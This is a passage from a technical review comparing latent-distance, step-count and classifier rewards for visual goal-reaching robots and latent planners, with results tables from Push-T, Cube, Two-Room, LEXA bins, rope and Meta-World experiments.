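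The Cube figure depends on what counts as the state. Hu and colleagues rescale nine variables to equal spread and weight them equally, and two of the nine encode the gripper's rotation. For one of those two, the linear probe on LeWorldModel has an R² of −0.26, which is worse than always guessing the average. Part of the state distance therefore rests on information that can't be recovered by the linear probe at all, so low leverage can't fully explain the zero. *SWIM* (Hu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) points out more generally that equal weights let redundant variables count the same change twice and let irrelevant ones obscure the changes that matter.

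Only three of the nine variables describe the cube. These correlations combine the hand and the object, as RIG's simulated scores did, so DINO-WM's correlation of 0.46 could come mostly from the arm. Measuring the correlation with the cube's position alone, while holding the arm still, would better test whether an encoder neglects the object.

### Does a closer match improve planning?

Hu and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel in two ways, both using privileged state during training but not during planning. Their proposed method, SCALE, adds a penalty of one minus the correlation between latent and state distances. Their control instead adds a small network that predicts the state from the embedding, which makes the state easier to read out without directly constraining the distances.

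As intended, the control raised the mean linear-probe R², to 0.98 on Push-T and 0.99 on Cube, which is higher than with SCALE. The rank correlations barely changed. This is good evidence, from real encoders and not just a constructed example, that latent distance doesn't necessarily follow the physical state even when a linear probe can recover that state accurately.

The table gives the changes in rank correlation and planning success relative to plain LeWorldModel. Planning uses a refined version of the cross-entropy method, and each success rate is an average over five search budgets, from 300 candidates and 30 rounds down to 10 candidates and 3 rounds.

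| Task | LeWorldModel success | State-prediction control | SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63.9% | +0.05 correlation, +5.2 points | +0.64, +4.4 | +0.57, −12.2 |
| Reacher | 78.8% | −0.01, +1.2 | +0.35, +2.6 | +0.28, −5.5 |
| Cube | 64.3% | +0.03, +4.1 | +0.56, +6.5 | +0.46, −1.8 |
| Two-Room | 82.5% | 0.00, +0.8 | +0.36, +10.2 | +0.44, +15.7 |
| PointMaze | 80.9% | 0.00, −2.2 | +0.28, +2.5 | −0.02, +9.5 |

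Two-Room gives the clearest evidence that the distance matters, since SCALE gained 10 points there and the control gained almost nothing. On Push-T, however, the control did at least as well as SCALE even though its correlation hardly improved. On Cube, the control achieved most of SCALE's gain. These are averages over two training runs per method, with standard deviations of one to four points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

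Pushing harder for correlation doesn't always raise success. On PointMaze, in a single training run, success was 80.2% without the SCALE penalty, 91.7% with a weight of 0.03 and 75.2% with a weight of 1.0. The ball has momentum, but the target distance used only position. Adding velocity to the target made only a small difference, so the cause of the drop isn't clear.

DINO-WM is the clearest example of a higher correlation without higher success. On Push-T, its latent distance has a correlation of 0.70 with the physical state, compared with 0.13 for LeWorldModel, but it succeeds less often. Even with the largest search budget and the standard cross-entropy method, DINO-WM reached 74.8% success and LeWorldModel 92.3%, so small budgets don't explain the difference.

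Prediction error is a likely reason. Hu and colleagues measured how far each predicted final embedding fell from the real one, as a fraction of the typical squared distance between unrelated outcomes. On Push-T the error was 0.28 for DINO-WM and 0.035 for LeWorldModel. DINO-WM did worse than LeWorldModel on Push-T and Reacher, where its prediction error was much larger, about the same on Cube, where the errors were similar, and better on Two-Room and PointMaze, where its error was smaller. Prediction error matches the success gap between these two planners better than the correlation does, though there are only five tasks. Push-T's success test also includes the block's angle, which DINO-WM's embedding encodes less accurately. A probe for the angle's sine had an R² of 0.59 for DINO-WM and 0.87 for LeWorldModel.

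Prediction error doesn't limit a reinforcement learning agent like RIG, so how closely latent distance follows the physical state could matter more for RIG than it does in these planning results.

### Latent distance saturates

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the low correlation on Push-T and explained it differently. They re-rendered each of 4,000 scenes with only one thing changed and measured how far LeWorldModel's embedding moved. Moving the block by one pixel shifted the embedding by 0.82 on average, while moving the pusher (the hand in this task) by one pixel shifted it by 0.28.

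The images are 224 pixels wide, the success test allows a position error of about 9 pixels, and the embeddings of two unrelated scenes are typically 19.7 apart. Moving the block 16 pixels shifts the embedding by 59% of the distance between unrelated scenes, and moving it 32 pixels shifts the embedding by 88%. The latent distance can grow little after that, so it is almost the same for a block 50 pixels from its goal as for one 150 pixels away.

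SIGReg probably causes this ceiling. Its target is a standard normal distribution in 192 dimensions, where two independent draws lie about √(2 × 192) ≈ 19.6 apart, nearly always within about 10% of that. If most unrelated scenes are almost equally far apart, ranking them by latent distance can't give much information. RIG also trains its encoder towards a standard normal distribution, so its latent distance may level off similarly, but these papers didn't test this.

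Bhosikar and colleagues then recomputed the correlation over 6.3 million pairs of scenes, divided by how close the true states were.

| Pairs of scenes | Median block separation (pixels) | Median latent distance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51 | 19.7 | 0.16 |
| Closest 0.1% | 4 | 8.0 | 0.57 |
| Closest 5% | 14 | 18.5 | 0.41 |
| Remaining 95% | 53 | 19.7 | 0.11 |

The remaining 95% of pairs lower the overall correlation to 0.16, which is close to Hu and colleagues' 0.13. Among scenes with similar block angles, the correlation was 0.47 at separations up to about 16 pixels and 0.02 at larger separations.

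Even at close range, latent distance follows the physical state only moderately. In the closest 5% of pairs, the median latent distance is already 94% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, because the pairs also differ in the block's angle and the pusher's position. Latent distance therefore gives useful guidance only within quite a small region.

### Two explanations of the same number

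Both papers find that latent distance tracks the physical state poorly over the whole range of Push-T states, and that a decoder can still recover the state. They disagree about why the correlation is low. Hu and colleagues attribute it to state information that barely influences latent distance. Bhosikar and colleagues find that the block's pose (its position and angle) influences the distance more than anything else in the scene, but that its contribution stops growing once the block is moderately far off.

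In a swap test, Bhosikar and colleagues copied only the block's pose from one scene into another, which reproduced 99% of the average squared latent distance between the two scenes. Copying only the pusher's position reproduced 44%. These figures add up to more than 100%, which couldn't happen if the block and the pusher each had their own perpendicular directions, as the state and the irrelevant numbers do in the metric leverage proof.

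A coiled spring shows how both sets of findings can hold. Suppose the embedding lies on the wire of a tightly wound spring, and the block's position determines how far along the wire it is. Height along the spring's axis gives the block's position exactly, so a linear decoder works perfectly. But most of the distance between two nearby points on the wire comes from going round the coil. This part of the distance grows at first, but it can't exceed the coil's width, and it rises and falls with each turn. Over longer ranges, latent distance therefore gives little information about how far apart two block positions are, even though those positions fully determine it.

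LeWorldModel's embedding seems to curve in this way. As the block moves, the embedding's direction of travel turns away from its initial direction. The cosine between the two directions is above 0.9 for a move of 2 to 4 pixels, 0.65 at 16 pixels and 0.28 at 32 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). It takes 52 of the embedding's roughly 101 active dimensions to capture 90% of its response to block position, so there is no single "block direction" with high or low leverage.

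For Push-T, Bhosikar and colleagues have better evidence about the cause because they changed the block and observed how the embedding changed. Hu and colleagues inferred weak influence from a low correlation combined with accurate probes. They also found that LeWorldModel's highest-variance principal directions predict the state less well than SCALE's do, but they tested this with a regression, and a nonlinear encoding could produce the same result.

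The detailed analysis covers one released model and one task. Its findings may extend to Cube, where moving only the cube by 8 cm shifted the embedding by a median squared distance of 222. If unrelated Cube scenes also lie about 19.6 apart, or 384 when squared, the shift is more than half of that squared distance. The cube's position would then have a substantial effect on the distance, even though the measured correlation is 0.00.

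The swap test is also relevant to embedding-only matches. When the start and goal are unrelated Push-T scenes, moving only the pusher to its goal pose leaves 99% of the squared latent distance, whereas moving only the block to its goal pose leaves 44%. In the hand-and-puck example, by contrast, moving only the hand left just 10%. So on Push-T with this encoder, an agent can't get a small latent distance by matching its own pose and ignoring a block that is far from its goal. This may not hold in a scene where a large arm fills much of the image, and Bhosikar and colleagues didn't repeat the swap test on Cube.

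Latent distance can also change when the physical state doesn't. When Bhosikar and colleagues re-rendered Reacher scenes, their renderer shifted the checkered floor slightly. The squared latent distance between the original and re-rendered images of the same arm pose was 223, more than the 193 from turning the arm by 23 degrees. Using such re-rendered images as goals cut success from 56% to about 30%, although the goal pose hadn't changed. They also show that someone can alter a goal image so that its embedding lies near that of a false target, with changes too small for a viewer to notice.

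### Success falls as the goal gets farther away

If latent distance is informative only near the goal, agents should do well on nearby goals and badly on distant ones. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with LeWorldModel. The paper sorts test episodes into five equal groups by the physical distance between start and goal. On Two-Room, where distance is the length of the shortest path through the door, success fell from 99.8% in the nearest group to 7.6% in the farthest. On Reacher, where distance is the difference in joint angles, it fell from 99.6% to 60%.

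These are first-hit success rates, and You and colleagues excluded episodes that already passed the test at the start. The agent could take twice as many actions as the recorded trajectory, so it had enough to reach the distant goals.

Distant goals would be harder under any method, but You and colleagues also isolated the effect of the distance calculation. They kept the encoder and predictor and replaced the straight-line latent distance with the length of a path made of short hops between neighbouring training embeddings. Success in the farthest group rose to 91% on Two-Room and to at least 99.4% on Reacher. The embeddings evidently held enough information to reach those goals, but the straight-line distance used it poorly.

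Two-Room is simple enough to map completely, because the agent's position determines the whole image. You and colleagues placed the agent at each of the 1,882 permitted positions and computed the latent distance to a goal. For one goal they examined closely, latent distance closely matched the ordering of positions by path length within 12 pixels of the goal, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the correlation over the whole map was −0.17. The task counts any position within 16 pixels of the goal as a success, so latent distance to this goal was most reliable at positions that already counted as successes.

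The map also had pockets of low latent distance far from the goal, where the planner got stuck. In three failed episodes, the agent stopped 93, 109 and 83 pixels from the goal along the shortest path, at positions that ranked in the lowest 5%, 30% and 3% of the whole map by latent distance. These episodes resemble embedding-only matches, since the agent stopped far from the goal at a position with relatively low latent distance. But the percentiles only compare positions on the same map, so the final latent distances may not have been small in absolute terms, and a strict threshold might have counted all three episodes as failures. Prediction error doesn't explain the pattern, because success at the shortest range fell from 92% to 84% when the simulator itself supplied the outcomes.

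The −0.17 and the 0.41 that Hu and colleagues report for the same task and type of model measure different things. Hu and colleagues compared latent distance with the straight-line distance between random pairs of positions, whereas You and colleagues used the walking distance to a single goal. Two points on either side of a wall can be close in a straight line but far apart on foot, so a latent distance that matched the straight-line distance perfectly could still lead an agent into the wall.

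The problem also occurs outside LeWorldModel and SIGReg. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, built a planner on I-JEPA, a general-purpose image encoder trained by other researchers, and kept the encoder frozen. Their version of the two-room task gave similar results. The planner succeeded in 21 of 25 episodes when start and goal were in the same room, and in 6 of 25 when they were in different rooms.

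A separate test of the encoder used 16 combinations of goal and room layout. For pairs of positions in the room opposite the goal, the position with the shorter path had the smaller latent distance 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. Over the whole map, the figure was 71.9%, and the rank correlation between latent distance and path length averaged 0.594. Close to the doorway, 39% of the steps that shortened the path increased the latent distance. The average correlation does not reflect the encoder's failure in the room opposite the goal, the half of the map where the agent most needs guidance.

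All these success rates come from latent planners, which can't account for the benefit of a detour that lasts longer than the plan. A reinforcement learning agent can in principle learn to take a lower reward now if a higher one follows. Flat regions and false pockets in its reward would still make the right behaviour harder to discover, but the planners' success rates don't measure how much harder.

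### A broader diagnostic and its failure on Cube

Since neither the correlation nor the probes predict success reliably, Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, tried a score that also covers the predictor and the search. VIScore multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

VIScore = erf(d_tol / (2√2 σ_roll)) × min(m/82, 1) × (1 − p)

- **Veracity**, the first factor, compares the typical prediction error σ_roll with d_tol, the latent distance that corresponds to the success test's tolerance. (The function erf rises smoothly from 0 towards 1.) If the prediction error is half of d_tol, veracity is 0.68, and if the two are equal, it is 0.38.
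- **Influence** uses m, a measure of how many distinguishable outcomes the agent's actions can produce given the predictor's error. Above 82, extra capacity no longer raises the score.
- **Sobriety** tests whether the search can exploit the predictor. Wu and colleagues take an action sequence from an expert recording and set the state that it really reached as the goal. They then let a small search look for a sequence with an even lower predicted latent distance. The fraction of cases in which it finds one is p.

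Wu and colleagues convert the physical success tolerance into a latent distance, d_tol, by finding pairs of images whose true states differ by about that tolerance and taking the median latent distance between them.

They then tested whether VIScore ranks models by their real success rates, using copies of each model saved at different stages of training. On models from training runs that they hadn't used to set the score's constants, its rank correlation with success was 0.84 on Push-T, 0.72 on Reacher and 0.83 on Two-Room. The correlation was lower on all three tasks for the accuracy of a probe for the physical state, at 0.38, 0.65 and 0.71. The probe's weak result on Push-T fits the earlier finding that a model can encode the state accurately without planning well.

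On Cube, the correlation between VIScore and success was −0.29, so models with higher scores tended to succeed slightly less often. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the gripper, which either closes on the cube or doesn't, while all three of VIScore's factors measure quantities that change smoothly. Influence also doesn't distinguish between the models on this task, because m has a median of 236, far above the cap of 82, and the factor equals 1 for every model.

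The negative sign may mean little, because the Cube models' success rates varied by no more than the sampling error of a single measurement. This is perhaps partly because many Cube episodes start with the cube already within tolerance. Wu and colleagues left Cube out of their combined figures because the success rates varied so little. The other diagnostics they tried had correlations between −0.18 and 0.01 on Cube.

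Their explanation is still plausible, and You and colleagues describe the same difficulty. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube is close in physical distance, and probably in latent distance, to one holding the cube, but only the second can lift it. Even a latent distance that tracked every position accurately could fail to distinguish the two.

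## Experiments that compare rewards by where the objects end up

To compare rewards, researchers can train the same agent with each one and score each version by the true outcome. Nair and colleagues did this with three rewards for RIG, but their score combined the position of the arm with the positions of the objects. Later experiments make it easier to tell whether an agent moved the objects or only its own body.

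### LEXA: one agent, two rewards

The main experiment is in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021). Its agent, LEXA, learns a world model from camera images and trains two policies on trajectories generated by that model. The explorer looks for outcomes that the model can't yet predict well, and the achiever practises reaching goal images drawn from those the robot has already collected. The achiever doesn't search at test time, so LEXA isn't a latent planner, but errors in the world model can still affect what the achiever learns.

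Mendonca and colleagues trained the achiever with two rewards:

- **Cosine reward:** r = Σ s̄ᵢ ḡᵢ, the cosine similarity between the world model's latent states for the current image and the goal image. The bars mean that each vector is scaled to length 1.
- **Step-count reward:** r = −d(e, e_g), where e and e_g are the embeddings of the current and goal images, and d is a network that estimates how many time steps it takes to get from one to the other. The network learns from pairs of moments in the same imagined trajectory. For a tenth of its training examples, it gets images from different trajectories, labelled with the maximum distance, so that it doesn't underestimate the distance to goals that are out of reach.

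The cosine reward covers the whole image, and the arm is the easiest part to match because the robot controls it directly. According to Mendonca and colleagues, this yields "poor policies that ignore objects". A misplaced block adds much more to the step count than a misplaced arm, which can cross the scene in a few steps. In the hand-and-puck example, moving only the hand would remove most of the latent distance but probably few of the remaining steps.

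They tested both versions in four simulated domains and scored each episode at its final step. The rates are averages over three training runs.

| Domain | Goals | Success test | Cosine reward | Step-count reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | One or two appliances, cabinets or switches | All objects in place, with tolerances set by eye | 6.0% | 37.5% |
| Bins | Arm position, or positions of blocks | All objects within 10 cm (the arm within 10 cm for reaching goals) | 45.8% | 69.4% |
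| Quadruped | Body pose | Largest error across all joints | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| Walker | Body pose | Largest error across all joints | 73.1% | 36.7% |

The step-count reward did better in both domains with objects, and the cosine reward did better in both domains where the robot's body is the whole goal. This reversal is the best evidence in the experiment, because if the step-count reward were simply easier to learn from, it should have done better in every domain.

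Mendonca and colleagues expected the cosine reward to do well on poses, where visual similarity is a good guide and the step-count network has to learn its distances from scratch. Counting steps helps with objects but may hurt with poses, because if a robot can change its pose in a few steps, the count is nearly the same for a nearly correct pose as for a correct one. At the best point in training, the step-count version succeeded on 97% of attempts at lying face down but only 17% at kneeling, where the cosine version reached 97%.

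The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The two rewards use different vectors, and the achiever collects half of the real experience that trains the world model. An achiever that rarely moves objects therefore gives the world model fewer examples of moving objects. This effect of the reward is indirect, and it would be weaker in an agent that learned from a fixed dataset.

Mendonca and colleagues also ran LEXA on Skew-Fit's pushing task, where the puck ended 2.3 cm from its goal on average, compared with 4.9 cm for Skew-Fit and 7.7 cm for RIG. They ran only the step-count version on this task, so the improvement could come from the reward, the world model or the explorer.

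### Reaching goals can hide a failure to move objects

In the bins domain, two of the eight goals only require the arm to reach a position. An agent that always reached those positions but never moved a block correctly would score 25%, higher than several of Mendonca and colleagues' baselines.

Three of those baselines are useful here. Skew-Fit trains on latent distance. DDL learns a step count but explores less effectively than LEXA. DIAYN trains a set of distinct skills and uses another network to pick the skill that best fits the goal image. The table gives success rates by goal at the best point in training, so the averages differ from the final rates above. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

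| Goal | LEXA, step count | LEXA, cosine | DDL | Skew-Fit | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach left | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 62% |
| Reach right | 94% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| Push one block to the front | 100% | 100% | 83% | 0% | 67% |
| Place one block at the front | 89% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push one block to the back | 56% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Push both blocks to the front | 94% | 50% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
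| Place both blocks at the front | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push both blocks to the back | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average, all eight goals | 76% | 63% | 38% | 18% | 16% |
| Average, six block goals | 69% | 50% | 17% | 2% | 11% |

Skew-Fit and DIAYN have similar success rates across all eight goals, but Skew-Fit almost never succeeds on the six block goals. Its 18% overall success rate comes almost entirely from moving the arm.

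Mendonca and colleagues report that DIAYN could reach simple goals but struggled with harder tasks such as pushing, "where it only matches the robot arm". DIAYN scored 67% on one pushing goal, which seems to conflict with this, but an arm can knock a block forward on the way to its own goal position. The paper doesn't give the final block distances, which would help settle the question. DIAYN's training reward isn't a distance to a goal image, so matching only the arm isn't unique to latent-distance rewards.

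Skew-Fit's failure is also only weak evidence against latent distance. Mendonca and colleagues attribute it to exploration, since Skew-Fit rarely came across the harder outcomes during training. Comparing the two LEXA versions is much more informative because they share an explorer.

That comparison also shows that "ignore objects" is too strong a description of the cosine agent in the bins. It pushed or placed a single block at the front every time and struggled mainly with two blocks. When Mendonca and colleagues trained a single agent on all the domains, the cosine version still pushed both blocks to the front in 85% of attempts, against 94% for the step-count version.

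The kitchen results fit their explanation better. The cosine agent succeeded 50% of the time on each of two cabinets and 8% of the time on the kettle. It failed on all six goals that involved two objects, while the step-count agent averaged 28% on them. The kitchen objects are harder to see than the blocks, so they probably have less influence on the cosine similarity. But the kitchen test also counts an attempt as a failure if the agent moves the right object and disturbs another, so the cosine agent's 6% success rate may understate how often it moved objects.

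### Four rewards for a rope

Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*, compared four rewards using the same reinforcement learning algorithm. One was pixel distance, and the other three were latent distances from encoders trained on the same random robot motion:

- **Variational autoencoder:** the kind of encoder that RIG uses.
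- **Inverse model:** learns to predict which actions led from one image to another.
- **Distributional planning network (DPN):** contains a small planner that looks for actions whose predicted result is close to the final image in the embedding. Training adjusts the encoder until the planner tends to recover the actions that the robot really took.

DPN needs no expert demonstrations because any sequence of actions, even a random one, is a correct way to reach the state where it ends.

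On a simulated reaching task with no object to move, the arm got near its goal with all three learned rewards. DPN was the most accurate, and pixel distance did badly. The learned rewards differed much more on a task where a gripper had to move a rope of seven pearls into a given shape. Yu and colleagues measured the average distance between matching pearls, which doesn't include the gripper's position. With DPN's reward, the error fell to about 0.05 cm over four goal shapes. Agents trained with the other three rewards failed to learn the task.

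The rope experiment is well controlled because the policy received only the gripper's position and velocity, so the rope could affect learning only through the reward. In a third task, pushing two objects on a table, the policy also received an embedding from whichever encoder supplied its reward. DPN's agent pushed both objects close to their goals, the inverse model's agent moved only one of them, and the autoencoder's agent made little progress. Part of that difference could come from the embedding the policy received rather than from the reward.

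Yu and colleagues also plotted all four distances along the trained rope agents' trajectories. The latent distances from the inverse model and the autoencoder fell to about zero once the gripper reached its position in the goal image, even though the rope didn't match the goal shape. With the inverse model, the gripper hadn't touched the rope. DPN's distance fell only when the rope approached the goal shape. These plots show embedding-only matches directly, with the latent distance and the outcome side by side, but they cover too few trajectories to establish how often such matches happen.

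The inverse model fails because the gripper's movement is usually enough to work out the actions, so training does little to make the encoder record the rope. DPN trains on the same random motion, so its advantage must come from the training objective. One plausible reason is that many paths lead the gripper to the same final position, and the rope's shape helps narrow down which path the gripper took.

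### A classifier that learns what counts as success

*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* replaces distance with a learned success classifier. Its method, FLO, trains the classifier on labelled examples of success and failure from many tasks, then adapts it to a new task using five images of success. The reward is the classifier's estimated probability of success, or zero when that probability is below a threshold. The distance-based rewards in the comparison used the distance to the closest of the same five images.

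The navigation test used reinforcement learning in a simulated first-person 3D world, where the agent had to approach a target object among distractors. A person judged 45 trials, five for each of nine tasks. A trial passed if the target appeared in the lower third of the agent's view at any moment, so this is a first-hit measure.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 33.0% |
| Autoencoder distance | 44.0% |
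| FLO classifier | 77.8% |

The gap between the two distances is about five trials, so it may be due to chance. FLO's lead of about 15 trials over the autoencoder is more convincing. Much of that lead probably comes from the labels. For each of 100 training tasks, FLO had 50 images labelled as near the target and 50 labelled as farther away, which trained it to respond to closeness to the target rather than to the rest of the view. The autoencoder trained on the same images without the labels.

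On the simulated rope described earlier, FLO's median error was 0.27, about half the error with either distance, while a reward based on the true state gave 0.16. In most of the tasks where FLO did poorly, the agent still raised its reward by finding rope shapes that the classifier wrongly accepted. This is the same kind of failure as an embedding-only match.

The paper also shows trajectories for arranging objects with a robot arm, planned by an agent that predicts future camera images. When the agent used distance in an autoencoder's embedding, it tried to match the arm's pose in the example image and ignored the task entirely. With pixel distance, it mostly did the same. Success did not depend on the arm's pose, so matching it achieved nothing. These trajectories are single illustrations.

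### Step counts in latent planners

LEXA's results might suggest that step counts are the better choice whenever a task involves objects. Results from latent planners in 2026 contradict this.

*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) extends LeWorldModel with a step-count estimate learned from the order of frames in recorded demonstrations. Bai and Xiong planned with either this estimate or latent distance, using the same trained network, test episodes and search procedure for both. They averaged the success rates over ten runs.

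| Task | Latent distance | Step count |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Reacher | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Push-T | 86.0% | 69.0% |

Latent distance also did better on Cube, by a smaller margin. The step count therefore did worse on both tasks with an object, the opposite of LEXA's pattern. Its small lead on Reacher depends on the planner there also counting the average distance along the plan. In single runs that scored only the end of the plan, the step count reached 74%, while the original LeWorldModel with latent distance reached 86%.

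Bai and Xiong also recorded whether failed Push-T episodes ended before or after the pusher touched the block. Out of 50 episodes, planning with the step count failed 1.3 times before contact and 14.3 times after it, averaged over three runs. Planning with latent distance never failed before contact and failed 6.0 times after it. The step-count planner therefore usually reached the block even in the episodes it failed.

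At least two differences from LEXA could explain this. Push-T's pusher is a small dot, and Bhosikar and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's embedding responds more strongly to the block than to the pusher, so latent distance already reflected the block's movement. Push-T also requires an accurate position and angle, whereas LEXA's blocks could be up to 10 cm off. A step count may help get an object roughly into place but be too coarse for the final adjustment.

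The arm's movement can also dominate a step count. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) tested latent planners on six object tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that LEXA's bins are also based on. Planning with latent distance and planning with a learned step count both solved 0% of them. The step count failed because the arm's travel time dominated the estimate. LEXA's argument depends on arm movements taking few steps compared with moving objects, which evidently isn't always true.

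A third score, which estimates the distance from hand to object before contact and from object to goal afterwards, raised average success to 68%. It rewards reaching for the object, which latent distance can penalise. But switching scores at contact isn't enough by itself. Bai and Xiong used the step count far from the block and latent distance near it, and reached 77.6% on Push-T, below the 86.0% for latent distance alone.

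In the Meta-World experiments, the researchers also measured how much the arm affects image distance relative to the object. They positioned the two independently, then compared moving only the hand by 5 cm with leaving only the object off target by the tolerance of the success test. Every image distance they tried gave more weight to the arm. This explains the 0% success rate for latent distance better than the rate alone could, because it shows which part of the image affects the score most before any planning takes place.

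### Scoring the hand and the object separately

None of these reward comparisons reports separate success rates for the hand and the object on the same episodes. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports separate rates on Push-T, but it compares ways of choosing actions rather than rewards. Object success requires the block to end within 20 units of its goal, on a canvas 512 units wide, and within 20 degrees of the right angle. Full success also requires the pusher to be in place.

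With DINO-WM's planner, the plan with the lowest predicted latent distance achieved object success on 53 of 64 tasks and full success on 44. So in at least nine tasks, the planner put the block in the right place but left the pusher in the wrong one, the reverse of the hand-and-puck failure. Under a single success rate, these episodes would have counted as ordinary failures.

Jia and colleagues also restricted the search to plans that end with the pusher at its goal. The pusher's position then matches the goal image about equally well in every candidate, so differences in latent distance should come mainly from the block. Full success rose from 44 to 56 tasks, but object success rose only from 53 to 56. The need to match the pusher therefore seems to have prevented few correct block placements on this task.

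In their experiments on Meta-World and RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, averaging similar recorded action sequences gave a higher full success rate than starting the planner's search from them, but most of the advantage came from placing the hand. Readers who saw only the full success rates could easily conclude that averaging was much better at moving objects.

### What the missing latent distances would add

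Together, LEXA and the rope experiment are good evidence that changing the reward can change which part of the scene an agent matches. They are weaker evidence about how often an agent matches the goal only in the embedding. LEXA's cosine agent scored 0% on placing both blocks, but Mendonca and colleagues don't report the cosine similarity it reached, so the agent may have satisfied its reward without doing the task, or it may have failed to optimise the reward.

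Some newer papers report both kinds of measure. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports final latent distance and success rate for the same start and goal pairs. On Push-T, the average distance ranged from 9.3 to 70.0 across five methods. The paper keeps success as its primary measure and says that latent error "complements success rate but does not replace it". The averages combine successful and failed episodes, so a low average could include failures that ended very close to the goal in the embedding.

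## Whether the actions the latent score prefers succeed

A latent planner's success rate depends partly on its latent distance, but also on how widely the planner searches and how often it replans from new images. A more direct test of the distance is to run the planner's candidate action sequences in the simulator and check whether those with the smallest latent distance end nearest the goal. Zhang and Li (2026) did this with two latent planners in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*

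### Running every candidate

Zhang and Li used the released models of DINO-WM and a related planner, JEPA-WM, without retraining them. The two planners share the frozen DINOv2 encoder but have different predictors. Both add a similar term for the robot's own position readings to the usual squared latent distance, at a tenth of the weight.

The four tasks are PointMaze, Push-T, Wall and Meta-World's reach-wall. In Wall, an agent goes through a door to a goal in another room, much as in Two-Room. In reach-wall, a robot arm moves its gripper to a point beyond a wall. Only Push-T has an object to move.

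Each task had 144 episodes. At the start of each episode, Zhang and Li collected four sets of 64 candidates, each lasting 30 time steps:

- **Last round:** the candidates in the final round of the planner's search.
- **First round:** the planner's initial random candidates, before the score has had any influence.
- **Recorded:** action sequences from the dataset that began near the episode's starting state.
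- **Hand-built:** simple sequences such as constant, random or wave-shaped actions.

They ran every candidate from the same starting state and computed its true cost:

J = (final distance from the goal) / (tolerance of the success test)

A candidate passes the test exactly when J is below 1. On Push-T, J is the larger of two ratios, one for the combined position error of the pusher and block and one for the block's angle error. Because the first combines both positions, the study can't show whether a badly chosen candidate left the pusher or the block out of position.

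To judge the score, Zhang and Li looked at the top-scored candidate ĉ, the one with the smallest predicted latent distance. Let J* be the lowest true cost in an episode's set and J̄ the average. The normalised regret, with both sums running over episodes, is

NR = Σ (J(ĉ) − J*) / Σ (J̄ − J*)

It is 0 if the top-scored candidate is always the best one, 1 if that candidate is only as good on average as a random pick, and above 1 if it is worse.

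Suppose a PointMaze search ends with four candidates, and the test allows an error of 0.5.

| Candidate | Predicted latent distance | Final distance from the goal | True cost J | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.6 | 1.2 | No |
| B | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| C | 0.70 | 1.0 | 2.0 | No |
| D | 0.75 | 1.4 | 2.8 | No |

The planner chooses A, which fails, although B would have succeeded. The average true cost is 1.6, so the normalised regret is (1.2 − 0.4)/(1.6 − 0.4), or 0.67. The difference in latent distance can be just as small in real experiments. In one of Zhang and Li's PointMaze searches, the top-scored candidate had a latent distance of 0.614 and missed the goal, while a candidate at 0.627 reached it.

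### How good the top-scored candidate was

The table gives the normalised regret for JEPA-WM, using a small search of 5 rounds with 64 candidates each.

| Task | Last round | First round | Recorded | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Reach-wall | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.99 | 0.25 |

On PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, the top-scored candidate was better than a random pick in every set, and DINO-WM gave similar results. The score is therefore informative, even though the correlations over random image pairs were weak.

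Regret was highest in the last round, though only slightly on Wall. The candidates in that round had already passed several rounds of selection by the same score, so they resembled each other, and Zhang and Li argue that the remaining differences are the ones the score distinguishes least well. However, normalised regret is relative to the spread within each set, so a regret of 61% in a set with a small spread may be a smaller absolute loss than 39% in a set with a large one.

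On PointMaze, the last round of the search contained at least one successful candidate sequence in 90.3% of episodes (130 of 144), but the top-scored candidate succeeded in only 56.2% (81). In the other 49 of those 130 episodes, the planner ranked a failing sequence above one that would have worked.

### Separating a wrong prediction from a misleading distance

Zhang and Li rescored each candidate using the image it actually led to, to separate errors in the predictor from faults in the latent distance. They also scored those real images against the goal of a different episode, which should ruin the ranking if it depends on the goal.

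| Task (JEPA-WM, last round) | Predicted outcome | Real outcome | Real outcome, wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Reach-wall | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

On PointMaze, nearly all the regret disappears when the score uses the real outcome instead of the predicted one, so the predictor caused the regret, not the latent distance. On Push-T, the regret hardly changes. The planner would have chosen poorly among its final candidates even with a perfect predictor, because the latent distance itself was misleading.

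Of these two problems, only the one on Push-T could affect a reinforcement learning agent like RIG.

Other researchers have also blamed the predictor for problems on Push-T. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 300 candidates from each of 64 starting states and correlated LeWorldModel's latent distance with the true error. Replacing predicted outcomes with real ones raised the rank correlation from 0.193 to 0.631 on Push-T and from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher. The correlation on Push-T improved for all five model families they tried, including DINO-WM.

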